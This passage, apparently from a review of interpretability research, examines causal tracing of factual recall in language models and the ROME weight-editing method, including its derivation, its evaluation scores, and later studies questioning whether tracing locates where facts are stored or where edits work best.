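The result was less robust when Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replaced the subject with another one instead of adding noise. For example, they paired "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with the same prompt about Kinkakuji Temple in Kyoto. On 145 such pairs, noise produced a clear MLP peak near layer 16 of GPT-2 XL, but swapping the subjects produced no salient peak there. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise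 as with swapped subjects.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's mechanisms as well as removing information, because the model never encountered such inputs in training. Their evidence comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain attention heads normally put 58% of their attention on the right name. With noise, they put 26% on the right name and 21% on the other. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, swapping produced a sharper peak than noise did.

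The two corruptions also remove different information. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a positive result identifies activations that deal with the difference between the clean and corrupted prompts. Noise removes everything about the Eiffel Tower, including that it is a landmark, while swapping in another landmark preserves the information that it is a landmark. Part of the peak with noise may therefore come from restoring such general information. Similarly, swapping two people with equally Swedish names but different countries of birth would leave the name cue in both runs, so restoring the cue could not explain a recovery.

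Restoring several layers at once makes the peak higher. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring a window of MLP layers together with the summed effects of restoring each layer alone. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the joint effect peaked at 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum. Single layers showed only a weak peak, at layer 15. They suggest that restoring a window may keep corrupted information from re-entering between the restored layers, or that several layers may together perform a computation that none can do alone. Under either explanation, the effect depends on the whole window. The best MLP window in the original experiment covered ten layers, from about layer 13 to layer 22, so its effect can't identify any one of them as the place where the model recalls a fact.

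The metric affects which token seems to matter. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of MLP layers at the last subject token and divided them by the effects at the middle tokens of the subject. With the original kind of noise, the ratio was 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for the logit difference between the correct answer and the answer for the paired subject, so the last subject token had the larger effect by the first measure and the smaller by the second. With swaps, the ratios were 4.33 and 1.22.

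Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences, as do Zhang and Nanda, because components add to logits and the softmax then distorts their contributions. Suppose that, in the Space Needle example, restoring one component raised the probability of "Seattle" from 0.001 to 0.03 (again an invented figure). Measured as probability, the component recovers about 3% of the total effect. The log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, measure the lead of "Seattle" over all other tokens combined, in logits. They rise from −6.9 to −3.5, and the clean run reaches 2.5, so by this measure the component recovers more than a third of the total effect.

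### Tracing other kinds of model

Meng and colleagues found similar traces in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, although attention in the first layers at the last subject token was more noticeable than in GPT-2 XL. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found the early MLP peak in GPT-2 XL and a small LLaMA model, but the strongest early effects came from attention in a small Qwen model and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen.

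When Choe and colleagues froze the early attention layers in the Qwen-based models, the effect hardly changed, which seemed to contradict the restoration results. They decided that freezing had failed to suppress attention properly. They then set the module outputs at the last subject token to zero over five consecutive layers and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens still related to the subject. They concluded that the early attention layers do contribute and that these models store factual associations there.

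The claim about storage is too strong. Without attention, the state at *le* can't include information from *Space* and *Need*, so the later layers never receive the full name, regardless of where the model stores its facts. Meng and colleagues offered a similar explanation for the early attention in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, suggesting that models with fewer layers have to gather the subject's name within a layer or two. Choe and colleagues also used only 100 facts in each evaluation, and their two Qwen-based models are hardly independent cases.

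#### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of smaller networks called experts, and a router selects a few for each token. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, examined whether the effect of restoring such a layer comes from one expert or from the selected group. They studied Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects 8 of 128 experts per layer, and Mixtral-8x7B, which selects 2 of 8. For each model, they used 128 facts to choose a layer and an expert, and another 128 to test those choices.

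Restoring all of layer 44 in the Qwen model raised the lead of the true object over a false one by 0.901 logits. A single expert accounted for 0.463 of that, or 51.4%. Its contribution was specific to the fact, since inserting the same expert's contribution from a different fact had no positive effect. But restoring this expert never made the correct token the model's top prediction. In layer 19 of Mixtral, the selected expert did worse than the other active expert, and only the selected pair did better than comparable pairs.

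Lu and colleagues made all of these changes at the last token of the prompt, so their results concern the late site. They didn't test whether recall happens at the last subject token. They also state that the effects don't identify where the models store knowledge.

#### Masked diffusion models

A masked diffusion model starts with blanks in place of the answer and fills them in over several steps. It uses the text on both sides, so its states at the subject's position can draw on later words, unlike those of a GPT-type model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, with two GPT-type models of similar size. All four showed an early-to-middle MLP peak at the last subject token. The diffusion models' peaks were weaker and more spread out, even for facts to which both kinds of model gave similar clean probabilities.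 Qwen2.5 and Dream, which was initialized from Qwen2.5, also showed an early attention effect. Disabling MLP layers, which tests whether they are necessary, supported the same location.

Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, replaced the subject with mask tokens, which LLaDA was trained on, instead of adding noise. Restoring windows of ten layers produced two peaks in the effect at the subject's tokens, in layers 0 to 8 and 18 to 25, both mainly due to MLP layers. When they restored one layer at a time, only attention in layer 0 stood out, with 0.23 of the total effect, and no MLP layer exceeded about 0.03. They concluded that the later peak was an artefact of the windows, which had added up many small, redundant contributions.

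The evidence for the early block was stronger, but only when its layers were restored together. Restoring any one of MLP layers 1 to 8 recovered at most 0.03, which would add up to at most 0.24, but restoring all eight together recovered 0.781. Restoring the attention of layer 0 as well raised this to 0.943. This supports Zhang and Nanda's suggestion that a group of layers can have an effect that no single layer has.

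Guo and colleagues also restricted which tokens the subject's tokens could attend to in layer 0. When they could attend only to the words of the relation, the layer kept 84% of its effect. So the early MLP layers in LLaDA work on a mixture of the subject and the question. Meng and colleagues hypothesized that MLP layers in GPT look up facts using the subject. That hypothesis would need revision for a model like LLaDA, even though the peak appears in a similar place.

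#### Images and speech

The early site can also weaken or disappear when a model receives the subject in a form other than text. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) used attribution patching, a fast approximation to this kind of experiment, on language models and on LLaVA-style models, which add image input to a language model. The language models showed both sites, but the LLaVA-style models showed only the later one, at the last token. This suggests that a subject in an image doesn't reach the early MLP layers in a form they can use.

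In *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) applied causal tracing to SpiritLM, a model built on Llama 2 that accepts both text and speech. They converted prompts from Meng and colleagues' collection into synthetic speech and kept those the model could answer at least approximately. With written prompts, the traces looked almost the same as in Llama 2. The effects were far smaller and more diffuse with spoken prompts, though still visible around the subject.

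SpiritLM could answer the spoken prompts that Modica and colleagues kept, so it may reach some of those answers by a path that tracing barely detects. But the experiment depends on finding the subject's name in the audio to corrupt it, and the researchers can't rule out that noise or errors in matching speech to text weakened the effect.

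## Editing one layer with ROME and what the edit changes

Meng and colleagues tested their storage hypothesis with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method meant to change a stored association by editing a single weight matrix. If a middle layer stores the association between the Space Needle and Seattle, then changing that association should make the model place the Space Needle in another city, however the question is worded, without affecting its answers about other landmarks.

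### The MLP matrix as an associative memory

ROME changes the second of an MLP layer's two matrices, called $B$ in the earlier formula and $W$ from here on. This matrix multiplies a vector $k$ to produce the layer's output $Wk$. In GPT-2 XL, $k$ has 6,400 numbers and $Wk$ has 1,600. Meng and colleagues treat $k$ as a key and $Wk$ as its value, an idea that goes back to work on linear associative memories in the 1970s. These keys and values are unrelated to those in attention heads.

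Any matrix can serve as such a memory. Let the columns of $K$ be a set of keys and the columns of $V$ the values that belong to them. The matrix that reproduces these values with the smallest total squared error satisfies

$$WKK^T = VK^T$$

To add a new pair $(k_*, v_*)$, we look for the matrix $\hat{W}$ that has the smallest error on the old pairs while giving exactly $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. The usual technique for problems with such a constraint (Lagrange multipliers) leads to

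$$\hat{W}KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$$

where $\Lambda$ is a vector still to be found. Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing $C$ for $KK^T$, leaves $(\hat{W} - W)C = \Lambda k_*^T$. The solution is

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T \qquad\qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The formula for $\Lambda$ comes from requiring that $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. The term added to $W$ is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name.

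The formula requires only $C$, which summarizes the directions in which keys tend to point, and not the individual old keys and values. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 keys that the model produced while processing Wikipedia articles. The derivation also assumes that $W$ already stores the old pairs as well as possible, which is an idealization because $W$ came from ordinary training.

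Rearranging the formula shows what the edit does to any other key $k$:

$$\hat{W}k = Wk + \alpha(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*) \qquad\qquad \alpha(k) = \frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

The edit completely replaces the old value with the new one for the edited key, where $\alpha = 1$, and changes nothing for a key with $\alpha = 0$.

Consider a two-dimensional example in which $W$ and $C$ are both the identity matrix, so that the layer returns every key unchanged. Let $(1,0)$ be the key for the Space Needle and also the value that stands for "Seattle". Let $(0,1)$ be the key for the Eiffel Tower and the value that stands for "Paris". To move the Space Needle to Paris, we set $k_* = (1,0)$ and $v_* = (0,1)$. Then $\Lambda = (0,1) - (1,0) = (-1,1)$, and

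$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix maps $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, so it now associates the Space Needle with Paris. It still maps $(0,1)$ to $(0,1)$, so the Eiffel Tower's stored location is unchanged.

Now suppose another Seattle landmark has the key $(0.8, 0.6)$, which is fairly similar to the Space Needle's. Before the edit, its value was $(0.8, 0.6)$, mostly "Seattle". After the edit, it is $(0, 1.4)$, all "Paris". Editing one subject therefore also changes the values of other subjects with similar keys, so the edit is more specific when the model's keys for different subjects are less alike.

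### From a fact to an update

To edit a real model, Meng and colleagues need a key for the subject and a value for the new object. They proceed in three steps:

1. They run the subject's name through the model after several short random openings, which the model itself generated. They read the key at the last subject token each time and take the average as $k_*$.
2. They search for a vector $v_*$ that would make the model give the new object if the layer output that vector at the last subject token.
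3. They put $k_*$ and $v_*$ into the formula and replace $W$ with $\hat{W}$.

The random openings help because a key depends partly on the text before the name. In the second step, the search looks for the vector $z$ that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

Here $o^*$ is the new object, $p$ is the prompt, $x_j$ is one of the random openings, and $P_z$ is the model's output when $z$ replaces the layer's output at the last subject token. The first term rewards a high probability for "Paris". The second compares the model's predictions for a prompt $p'$, "The Space Needle is a", with those of the unedited model, to keep the edit from changing what the model predicts about the kind of thing the Space Needle is.

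In GPT-2 XL, ROME edits layer 18, near the centre of the MLP peak found by causal tracing. An edit takes about two seconds.

The search can return any vector that makes the later layers produce the word "Paris", even one that the layer would never output by itself. It doesn't identify and copy the model's own representation of Paris.

### ROME's scores and the case for storage

Meng and colleagues inserted false facts from CounterFact one at a time and calculated three scores. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model, given the prompt from the edit, assigns the new object a higher probability than the true one. The paraphrase score is the same measure for reworded prompts. Specificity is the share of prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the true object remains more probable than the new one. After an edit to Gazi University, for example, the neighbouring subjects are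 other institutions in Ankara. The table gives the percentages for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL.

| | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning here means training one layer further on the new fact, and the constrained version limits how much each weight can change. MEND uses a second network to predict the weight changes. The knowledge neuron method adjusts a few neurons. ROME was the only method that generalized to paraphrases without affecting many neighbouring subjects. In 2,000 edits to GPT-J, it scored 99.9 for efficacy, 99.1 for generalization and 78.9 for specificity, which was 83.0 before editing.

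The edited models also used the new facts in free text. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, GPT-2 XL placed it opposite St. Peter's Basilica. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, it credited him with inventing the first vaccine. It still described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer, a mistake the unedited model also made. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from ROME with texts from constrained fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's texts as more consistent with the inserted fact, but found those texts somewhat less fluent.

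Meng and colleagues took these results as support for their storage hypothesis. An edit that only taught the model to repeat a phrase would have failed on the paraphrases, and one that made "Rome" more probable everywhere would have failed on the neighbouring subjects. Edits also worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, where their traces had shown the early peak. When they edited attention weights in a later layer instead, the model put the Eiffel Tower in Rome when given the original prompt, but associated it with France and Paris when asked what the Eiffel Tower is.

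These results show that a middle MLP layer can hold an association that behaves much like a fact, but the model may store its own facts elsewhere, since the edit may only have added a stronger association.

The unedited model's scores give some reason to suspect this. In 22.2% of the records, GPT-2 XL gave the false object a higher probability than the true one before any edit. It may have encoded some of these true facts too weakly to recall them, but it was certainly not answering from them. ROME's efficacy was 100.0%, so it worked on these records too, and an edit can evidently succeed when the model has no usable stored fact to replace.

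### Reversed statements, synonyms and grammar

A paraphrase changes the words around the subject but not the subject or the object. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, tested whether edits also carry over to other statements that follow from the new fact. They were examining what they call the knowledge neuron thesis, the view that models recall facts through MLP weights that work like a key-value memory. The name comes from earlier work by Dai and colleagues, who traced each fact to a few MLP neurons, usually two to five.

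In one test, Niu and colleagues checked whether edits were symmetric. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the edited model should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". The researchers made 703 edits of this kind and 234 in the opposite direction. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer to the reversed question became more probable than the original one.

The other test, on synonyms, used 568 statements about people's fields of work. For example, after an edit that changes the Greek philosopher Anaxagoras's field from philosophy to linguistics, the model should give "linguist" a higher probability than "philosopher" when it describes him.

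On the original prompts, ROME succeeded in at least 96% of cases in GPT-2 XL and in all cases in Llama 2 7B. Its scores for symmetry and synonyms were much lower in both models. One edit made GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain" and "odontalgia".

ROME's formula suggests why. An edit has a large effect only if the key at the last subject token is similar to $k_*$, and the key for "tooth pain" may be quite different from the key for "toothache". The name Anaxagoras is the same in both prompts, so the weakness there more likely lies in the value, which the search optimized to produce "linguistics" without rewarding "linguist".

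The symmetry test is less damaging to ROME than it looks. Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged that each ROME edit works in only one direction, so changing both takes two edits. Facts learned in training have a similar weakness, since most models in the WikiProfile study did worse when a question reversed the order of the source text. The test also requires a change that the edit didn't clearly imply. Making Rome the capital of Canada doesn't mean that it has stopped being the capital of Italy, so a model that still answers "Italy" may be showing the specificity that other tests reward.

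Niu and colleagues cite another test that avoids this problem. If an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the city where he studied should change from Dublin to Boston. Editing methods passed such tests only about 50% of the time, compared with about 90% for paraphrases of the edited fact.

The team also applied the same methods to grammar. Using the procedure for locating knowledge neurons in BERT, they found one neuron for the plural words "these" and "those" and another for the singular "this" and "that". Setting the plural neuron to zero lowered the probability of other plural words, such as "both" and "several". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but more often goes with a plural one. This suggests that the neuron responds to which words tend to occur together and not strictly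 to grammatical number. Switching off such neurons had a small effect, reversing at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word.

Niu and colleagues also used ROME to edit grammar, changing the verb after "The authors near the taxi drivers" from "are" to "is". GPT-2 XL then also wrote "The authors near the dancers is", but it still used "are" for pilots. Yet when Niu and colleagues traced grammatical prompts, they couldn't find the clear division between an early MLP site and a late attention site that Meng and colleagues had reported for facts.

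They conclude that MLP weights store complex "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge, though this depends partly on what one counts as knowledge. Their experiments support the weaker claim that ROME's success with facts doesn't show that it has found a mechanism specific to facts, since ROME can attach a new continuation to a subject whether or not the connection is factual. But MLP layers could store both facts and grammatical patterns, in which case we would expect the same methods to work on both.

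### Negated questions and true-or-false checks

Meng and colleagues always tested whether the model gives the new object as the answer to some question about the subject. These tests would miss an edit that makes the model produce this object almost regardless of the question. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for such edits by asking questions to which the new object is the wrong answer.

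They tested nine methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with 2,000 edits from each of four datasets. All nine follow ROME's approach of finding a key at the last subject token and a value that yields the new object, but ROME was not among them. One is MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, which spreads many edits over several layers.

In one example from Liu and colleagues, the edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. They then had the model complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". A model that had learned the new fact should not answer "English". They also made the edit with the sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English" and then asked the ordinary question. Finally, they asked the edited models whether the statement "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" was true or false.

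The table shows the lowest and highest percentages among the nine methods for Llama 3. The first three columns show how often the model produced the new object exactly, which is the wrong answer in the second and third. The last column shows how many of the statements the model accepted as true.

| Dataset | Ordinary question | Negated question | Negated edit, ordinary question | True-or-false check |
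|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 95.6–98.4 | 66.9–76.7 | 75.6–86.4 | 46.1–76.5 |
| zsRE | 93.6–96.4 | 83.0–88.6 | 81.9–91.9 | 60.0–70.9 |
| MQuAKE | 77.9–96.7 | 52.4–64.9 | 67.3–81.8 | 16.3–34.2 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.1–78.3 | 4.2–8.2 | 34.2–55.8 | 45.8–65.8 |

The word "not" made surprisingly little difference in three of the four datasets. Qwen2.5 gave similar results for negated questions but did worse on the true-or-false check, where it accepted only 27.0–37.3% of Multi-CounterFact statements. Accuracy on this check excludes statements that the model called true both before and after the edit, which lowers the scores somewhat.

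Wiki-Counterfact seems to be an exception, since Llama 3 rarely answered its negated questions with the new object. But Liu and colleagues also report a looser measure, which only compares the probabilities of the new and old objects. By this measure, the edited models favoured the new object in 76–81% of the negated questions from Wiki-Counterfact, so the edit had still pushed them towards the wrong answer.

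Liu and colleagues compare editing to adversarial attacks, in which a tiny change to an image makes a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. Both search for a small change that produces a chosen output, without requiring the change to make sense in any other respect. Token order makes unintended effects more likely, because a GPT-type model computes its state at the end of "Darrieux" before it reaches "is" or "is not", so the same inserted value has to serve both sentences. The search optimizes this value to produce "English", with no penalty for producing it in the wrong place. This also explains how an edit with the sentence "is not English" can teach a model that Darrieux's mother tongue is English.

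However, Liu and colleagues give no figures for how unedited models complete the negated questions. If Llama 3 often completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French" before the edit, then part of the failure is due to how the model handles negation and would affect facts from training as well. The true-or-false results are harder to explain this way, because the model only has to recognize the new fact.

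### Reversing edits with a single mask

None of these tests shows what happened to the original fact. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, argue that ROME and MEMIT suppress original facts without erasing them. The researchers looked for a small set of weights that all edits depend on, so that removing them would restore the original answers.

Their tool is a binary mask, which has a one or a zero for each weight in the edited matrix. Multiplying the matrix by the mask, entry by entry, keeps some of the edited weights and sets the others to zero. For ROME, they trained one mask per model on 3,000 separate edits from CounterFact and tested it on 1,700 others involving the same ten relations. They counted an edit as reversed if the original object again became more probable than the new one.

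| Method and model | Weights removed | Training edits reversed | Unseen edits reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% |

Without the mask, the original object was more probable than the new one in only 0.2% of ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL. The edits also raised the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and the mask brought it down to 25.7.

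Holmov and colleagues then examined how much each layer contributed to the logit of the original or new object. In unedited GPT-2 XL, the MLP layer that ROME edits added 0.13 to the logit of the original object. After editing, it added 4.55 to the logit of the new one, 35 times as much. Attention in later layers also contributed far more than usual, while the later MLP layers changed little. With the mask in place, most of the extra contribution from attention disappeared. They conclude that an edit works by inserting a signal so strong that later attention heads pick it up at the expense of the original fact. This fits the way ROME chooses its value, since the search favors a high probability for the new object and does little to keep the signal at a normal strength.

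They also applied the mask while ROME was making its edits. The success rate fell from 98% to 38%, which they take as evidence that edits need the weights the mask removes. This is good evidence about how ROME normally operates. But they had trained the mask specifically to defeat ROME's edits to that layer, so the result doesn't rule out successful edits elsewhere in the model, and more than a third of the edits succeeded even with the mask.

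### Whether the mask creates the answers it recovers

Holmov and colleagues trained the mask to bring back the original answers, which raises the question of whether it uncovers them or helps to produce them. One part of the training objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{restoration}} = -\big[\log P(o \mid x) - \log P(o^* \mid x)\big]$$

where $o$ is the original object and $o^*$ the new one. Training penalizes the mask until this loss is at most −3, which means that the original object has to be at least $e^3$, or about 20, times as probable as the new one. Another part pulls the model's entire output towards that of the unedited model. The objective thus uses the original answers in two ways, and the high scores on training edits show little more than that the training worked.

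The unseen edits are better evidence because nearly all of them concern subjects that were not in the training set, so the mask can't have memorized their answers. It might still have learned which objects are usually correct for the ten relations, but that would help little because CounterFact draws its false objects from the correct answers to other records with the same relation. The mask also reversed edits involving ten new relations, 77% of them in GPT-2 XL but only 59% in Llama 3.2.

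Two methods that don't use the original answers are even more convincing. Holmov and colleagues set to zero the 30% of weights that the edit had changed most, which reversed over 90% of edits in both GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the mask, split the edited matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices, ordered by size, and removed the largest few. This method requires no training, no access to the original weights and no information about the edit.

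Youssef and colleagues tested this on 310 ROME edits to each of four models and checked whether the next token matched the unedited model's prediction. With the best number of components removed, the tokens matched for 94% of edits in GPT-2 XL, 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% in Qwen2.5. In GPT-2 XL, they matched for 87% of edits when only the largest component was removed. That component pointed in almost the same direction as ROME's update (cosine similarity 0.98), so a single edit had become the most prominent feature of the matrix.

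So the training objective can't be the main reason the original answers return, but it may have inflated the mask's scores. Unedited GPT-2 XL favoured the true object in about 78% of the records that Meng and colleagues tested, and the mask restored this preference in 82% of unseen edits. The ten relations that Holmov and colleagues used may be easier. If they aren't, the mask produced some correct preferences that the unedited model didn't have.

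Holmov and colleagues write that original knowledge resurfaces. They also checked whether the masked model's top prediction matched the unedited model's, and for unseen ROME edits to GPT-2 XL it did in 77% of cases. This shows that the model largely returns to its earlier behaviour, but not that this behaviour rested on stored facts. In their sample, unedited GPT-2 XL gave the original objects an average probability of only 0.045, so its top prediction was probably often some other word. If the model had favoured "French" over "English" for Danielle Darrieux because of how her name looks, reversing the edit would restore that guess just as it would restore a fact.

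### What a shallow edit reveals about the original fact

Someone who believes that MLP layers store facts can accept most of these criticisms. The association that ROME inserts may be shallow, in that it depends on the exact name and ignores negation, but ROME creates it with a few steps of optimization on one prompt. The model may have learned the original association from thousands of sentences, with different names for the subject and many related facts, so the original could be much richer. The edit's flaws are therefore evidence only about the new association. If the original fact survives the edit, as Holmov and colleagues argue, that even suggests that the model had encoded it more robustly than the edit encoded the new one.

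This defence also weakens the case for the storage hypothesis, because Meng and colleagues inferred that facts are stored in middle MLP layers partly from being able to insert one there that behaved like a fact. If inserted associations differ so much from learned ones that failed edits don't count against the hypothesis, then successful edits can't be strong evidence for it.

Holmov and colleagues' experiment zeroing the most changed weights is more informative about the original association, because it also removes part of what the layer did before the edit. According to ROME's formula, the weights that change most connect the most distinctive parts of the subject's key to the layer's output. Setting them to zero should therefore remove much of the layer's original response to the subject as well as the new one. Yet the original object became more probable than the new one in over 90% of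 cases. If the original preference had depended mainly on this layer's response to the subject, it should have disappeared along with the edit.

This counts against the idea that a fact is stored in the layer ROME rewrites. It doesn't rule out a weaker version of the storage hypothesis, which Meng and colleagues also proposed. In that version, several middle layers each contribute to the answer, and the others can make up for the loss of one.

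## Why tracing does not predict where editing works

Meng and colleagues chose layer 18 for ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL because their traces, averaged over many facts, peaked near there. On average, then, tracing points to a layer where editing works. But if a trace shows where a model stores a particular fact, a fact whose trace peaks at layer 17 should be easier to change there than at layer 5. Hase and colleagues tested this and found almost no relationship between where a fact's trace peaks and where the fact is easiest to change.

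### Comparing tracing and editing for each fact

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" studies GPT-J, a 28-layer model in which ROME normally edits layer 6. The experiments used 652 facts from about a tenth of CounterFact, keeping a fact only if the correct object appeared in the first 36 tokens of the model's greedy continuation. GPT-J passed this fairly loose test on 32.6% of prompts.

For each fact, they restored MLP outputs in windows of five layers and recorded the largest effect at any token, as a fraction of the total effect. They then used ROME to insert a false object at layer 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 or 28, and measured success by the rewrite score:

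$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{edited}}(o^*) - P(o^*)}{1 - P(o^*)}$$

Here $P(o^*)$ is the probability of the new object before the edit. An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5 because it achieves half of the possible increase.

The traces peaked in different layers for different facts, and a substantial fraction peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Some of this spread depends on window size. A ten-layer window centred on layer 1 can restore only layers 1 to 5, which favours layer 5 over the layers below it. Narrower windows move such peaks towards the ends of the model.

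Edits worked at nearly every tested layer, with an average rewrite score of 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at all the others except the last. At layer 6, facts with larger tracing effects had slightly lower rewrite scores (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues then used linear regression to predict the rewrite score of each edit from the layer, the tracing effect at that layer, or both. They compared the predictions by $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores that a regression accounts for:

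$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the score of one edit, $\hat{y}_i$ the predicted score and $\bar{y}$ the average. Always guessing the average gives an $R^2$ of 0, and perfect prediction gives 1.

| Predictor | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Edit layer | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Once the layer is known, the tracing effect accounts for only another 0.1% of the variation.

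### How much there was to predict

The $R^2$ of 0.947 mostly reflects the failure of edits at layer 28. Average scores are above 96% at all the other layers, so differences among them can explain little of the variation. The prediction errors that Hase and colleagues report imply that the average score at layer 28 was close to zero. We would expect this from the architecture, because ROME inserts its new value at the last subject token, and layer 28 is the final layer, so no later attention can carry that value to the end of the prompt.

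Rewrite scores were also near-perfect elsewhere, so there was very little variation for tracing to predict. The rewrite score alone is therefore a weak test of whether traces are informative.

When Hase and colleagues scored ROME's edits on paraphrased prompts, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. For an average of the rewrite, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, the tracing effect added 0.9 percentage points to the variation explained, and at most layers edits to facts with larger tracing effects scored somewhat lower. The conclusion also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, for traces taken only at the last subject token, and for a different localization method that sets MLP outputs to zero.

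The best layer to edit also depends on what the edit should preserve. Hase and colleagues measured how much each edit disturbed the model's general description of the subject. Later layers were usually better by this measure, contrary to the trend for most other scores.

Tracing may still identify a region that works for most facts. Park and Jo edited 500 facts at once in each of their diffusion models, varying the token and the layers. Edits worked best at the last subject token in early-to-middle layers. These layers overlapped with the traced site but didn't match it exactly, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by testing edits directly. *Moir* (2026), a paper on knowledge editing, still uses tracing to choose layers, editing the seven adjacent ones with the largest combined indirect effect. The GPT-J results don't rule out using tracing to find a generally suitable region, but they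 do count against using a fact's own trace to choose where to edit it.

### Four altered editing tasks

An ordinary edit inserts a false answer, whereas tracing recovers a true one. Hase and colleagues devised four other tasks to test whether this difference explains the mismatch. In their example, the ordinary edit changes the model's answer to the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" from "Spain" to "Sweden".

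- **Tracing reversal** makes the model give the answer it gave when the subject was noisy.
- **Fact erasure** lowers the probability of "Spain".
- **Fact amplification** raises the probability of "Spain".
- **Fact forcing** adds noise to the university's name and makes the model answer "Spain" anyway.

They tried each task with ROME, with MEMIT, and with constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five. MEMIT spread each edit over five layers, so the edited layers could match the five that tracing restored. The table shows how much adding the tracing effect raised the $R^2$ of a regression that already included the layer as a predictor.

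| Task | Fine-tuning, one layer | Fine-tuning, five layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary edit | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Tracing reversal | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.006 |
| Fact erasure | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fact amplification | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Fact forcing | 0.027 | 0.032 | 0.003 | 0.009 |

The erasure result is perhaps the most surprising, since knowing where a fact is stored should help with deleting it. A possible explanation is that the task only requires "Spain" to become less probable, which an edit to another layer could achieve by suppressing the answer.

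Fact forcing is the closest match to tracing because both start from a noisy name and try to recover the correct answer. With five-layer fine-tuning, adding the tracing effect to the layer as a predictor raised $R^2$ from 0.634 to 0.666, which explained about 9% of the variation that the layer alone had left unexplained. Even here, editing an early-to-middle layer for every fact worked better than choosing each fact's layer from its trace.

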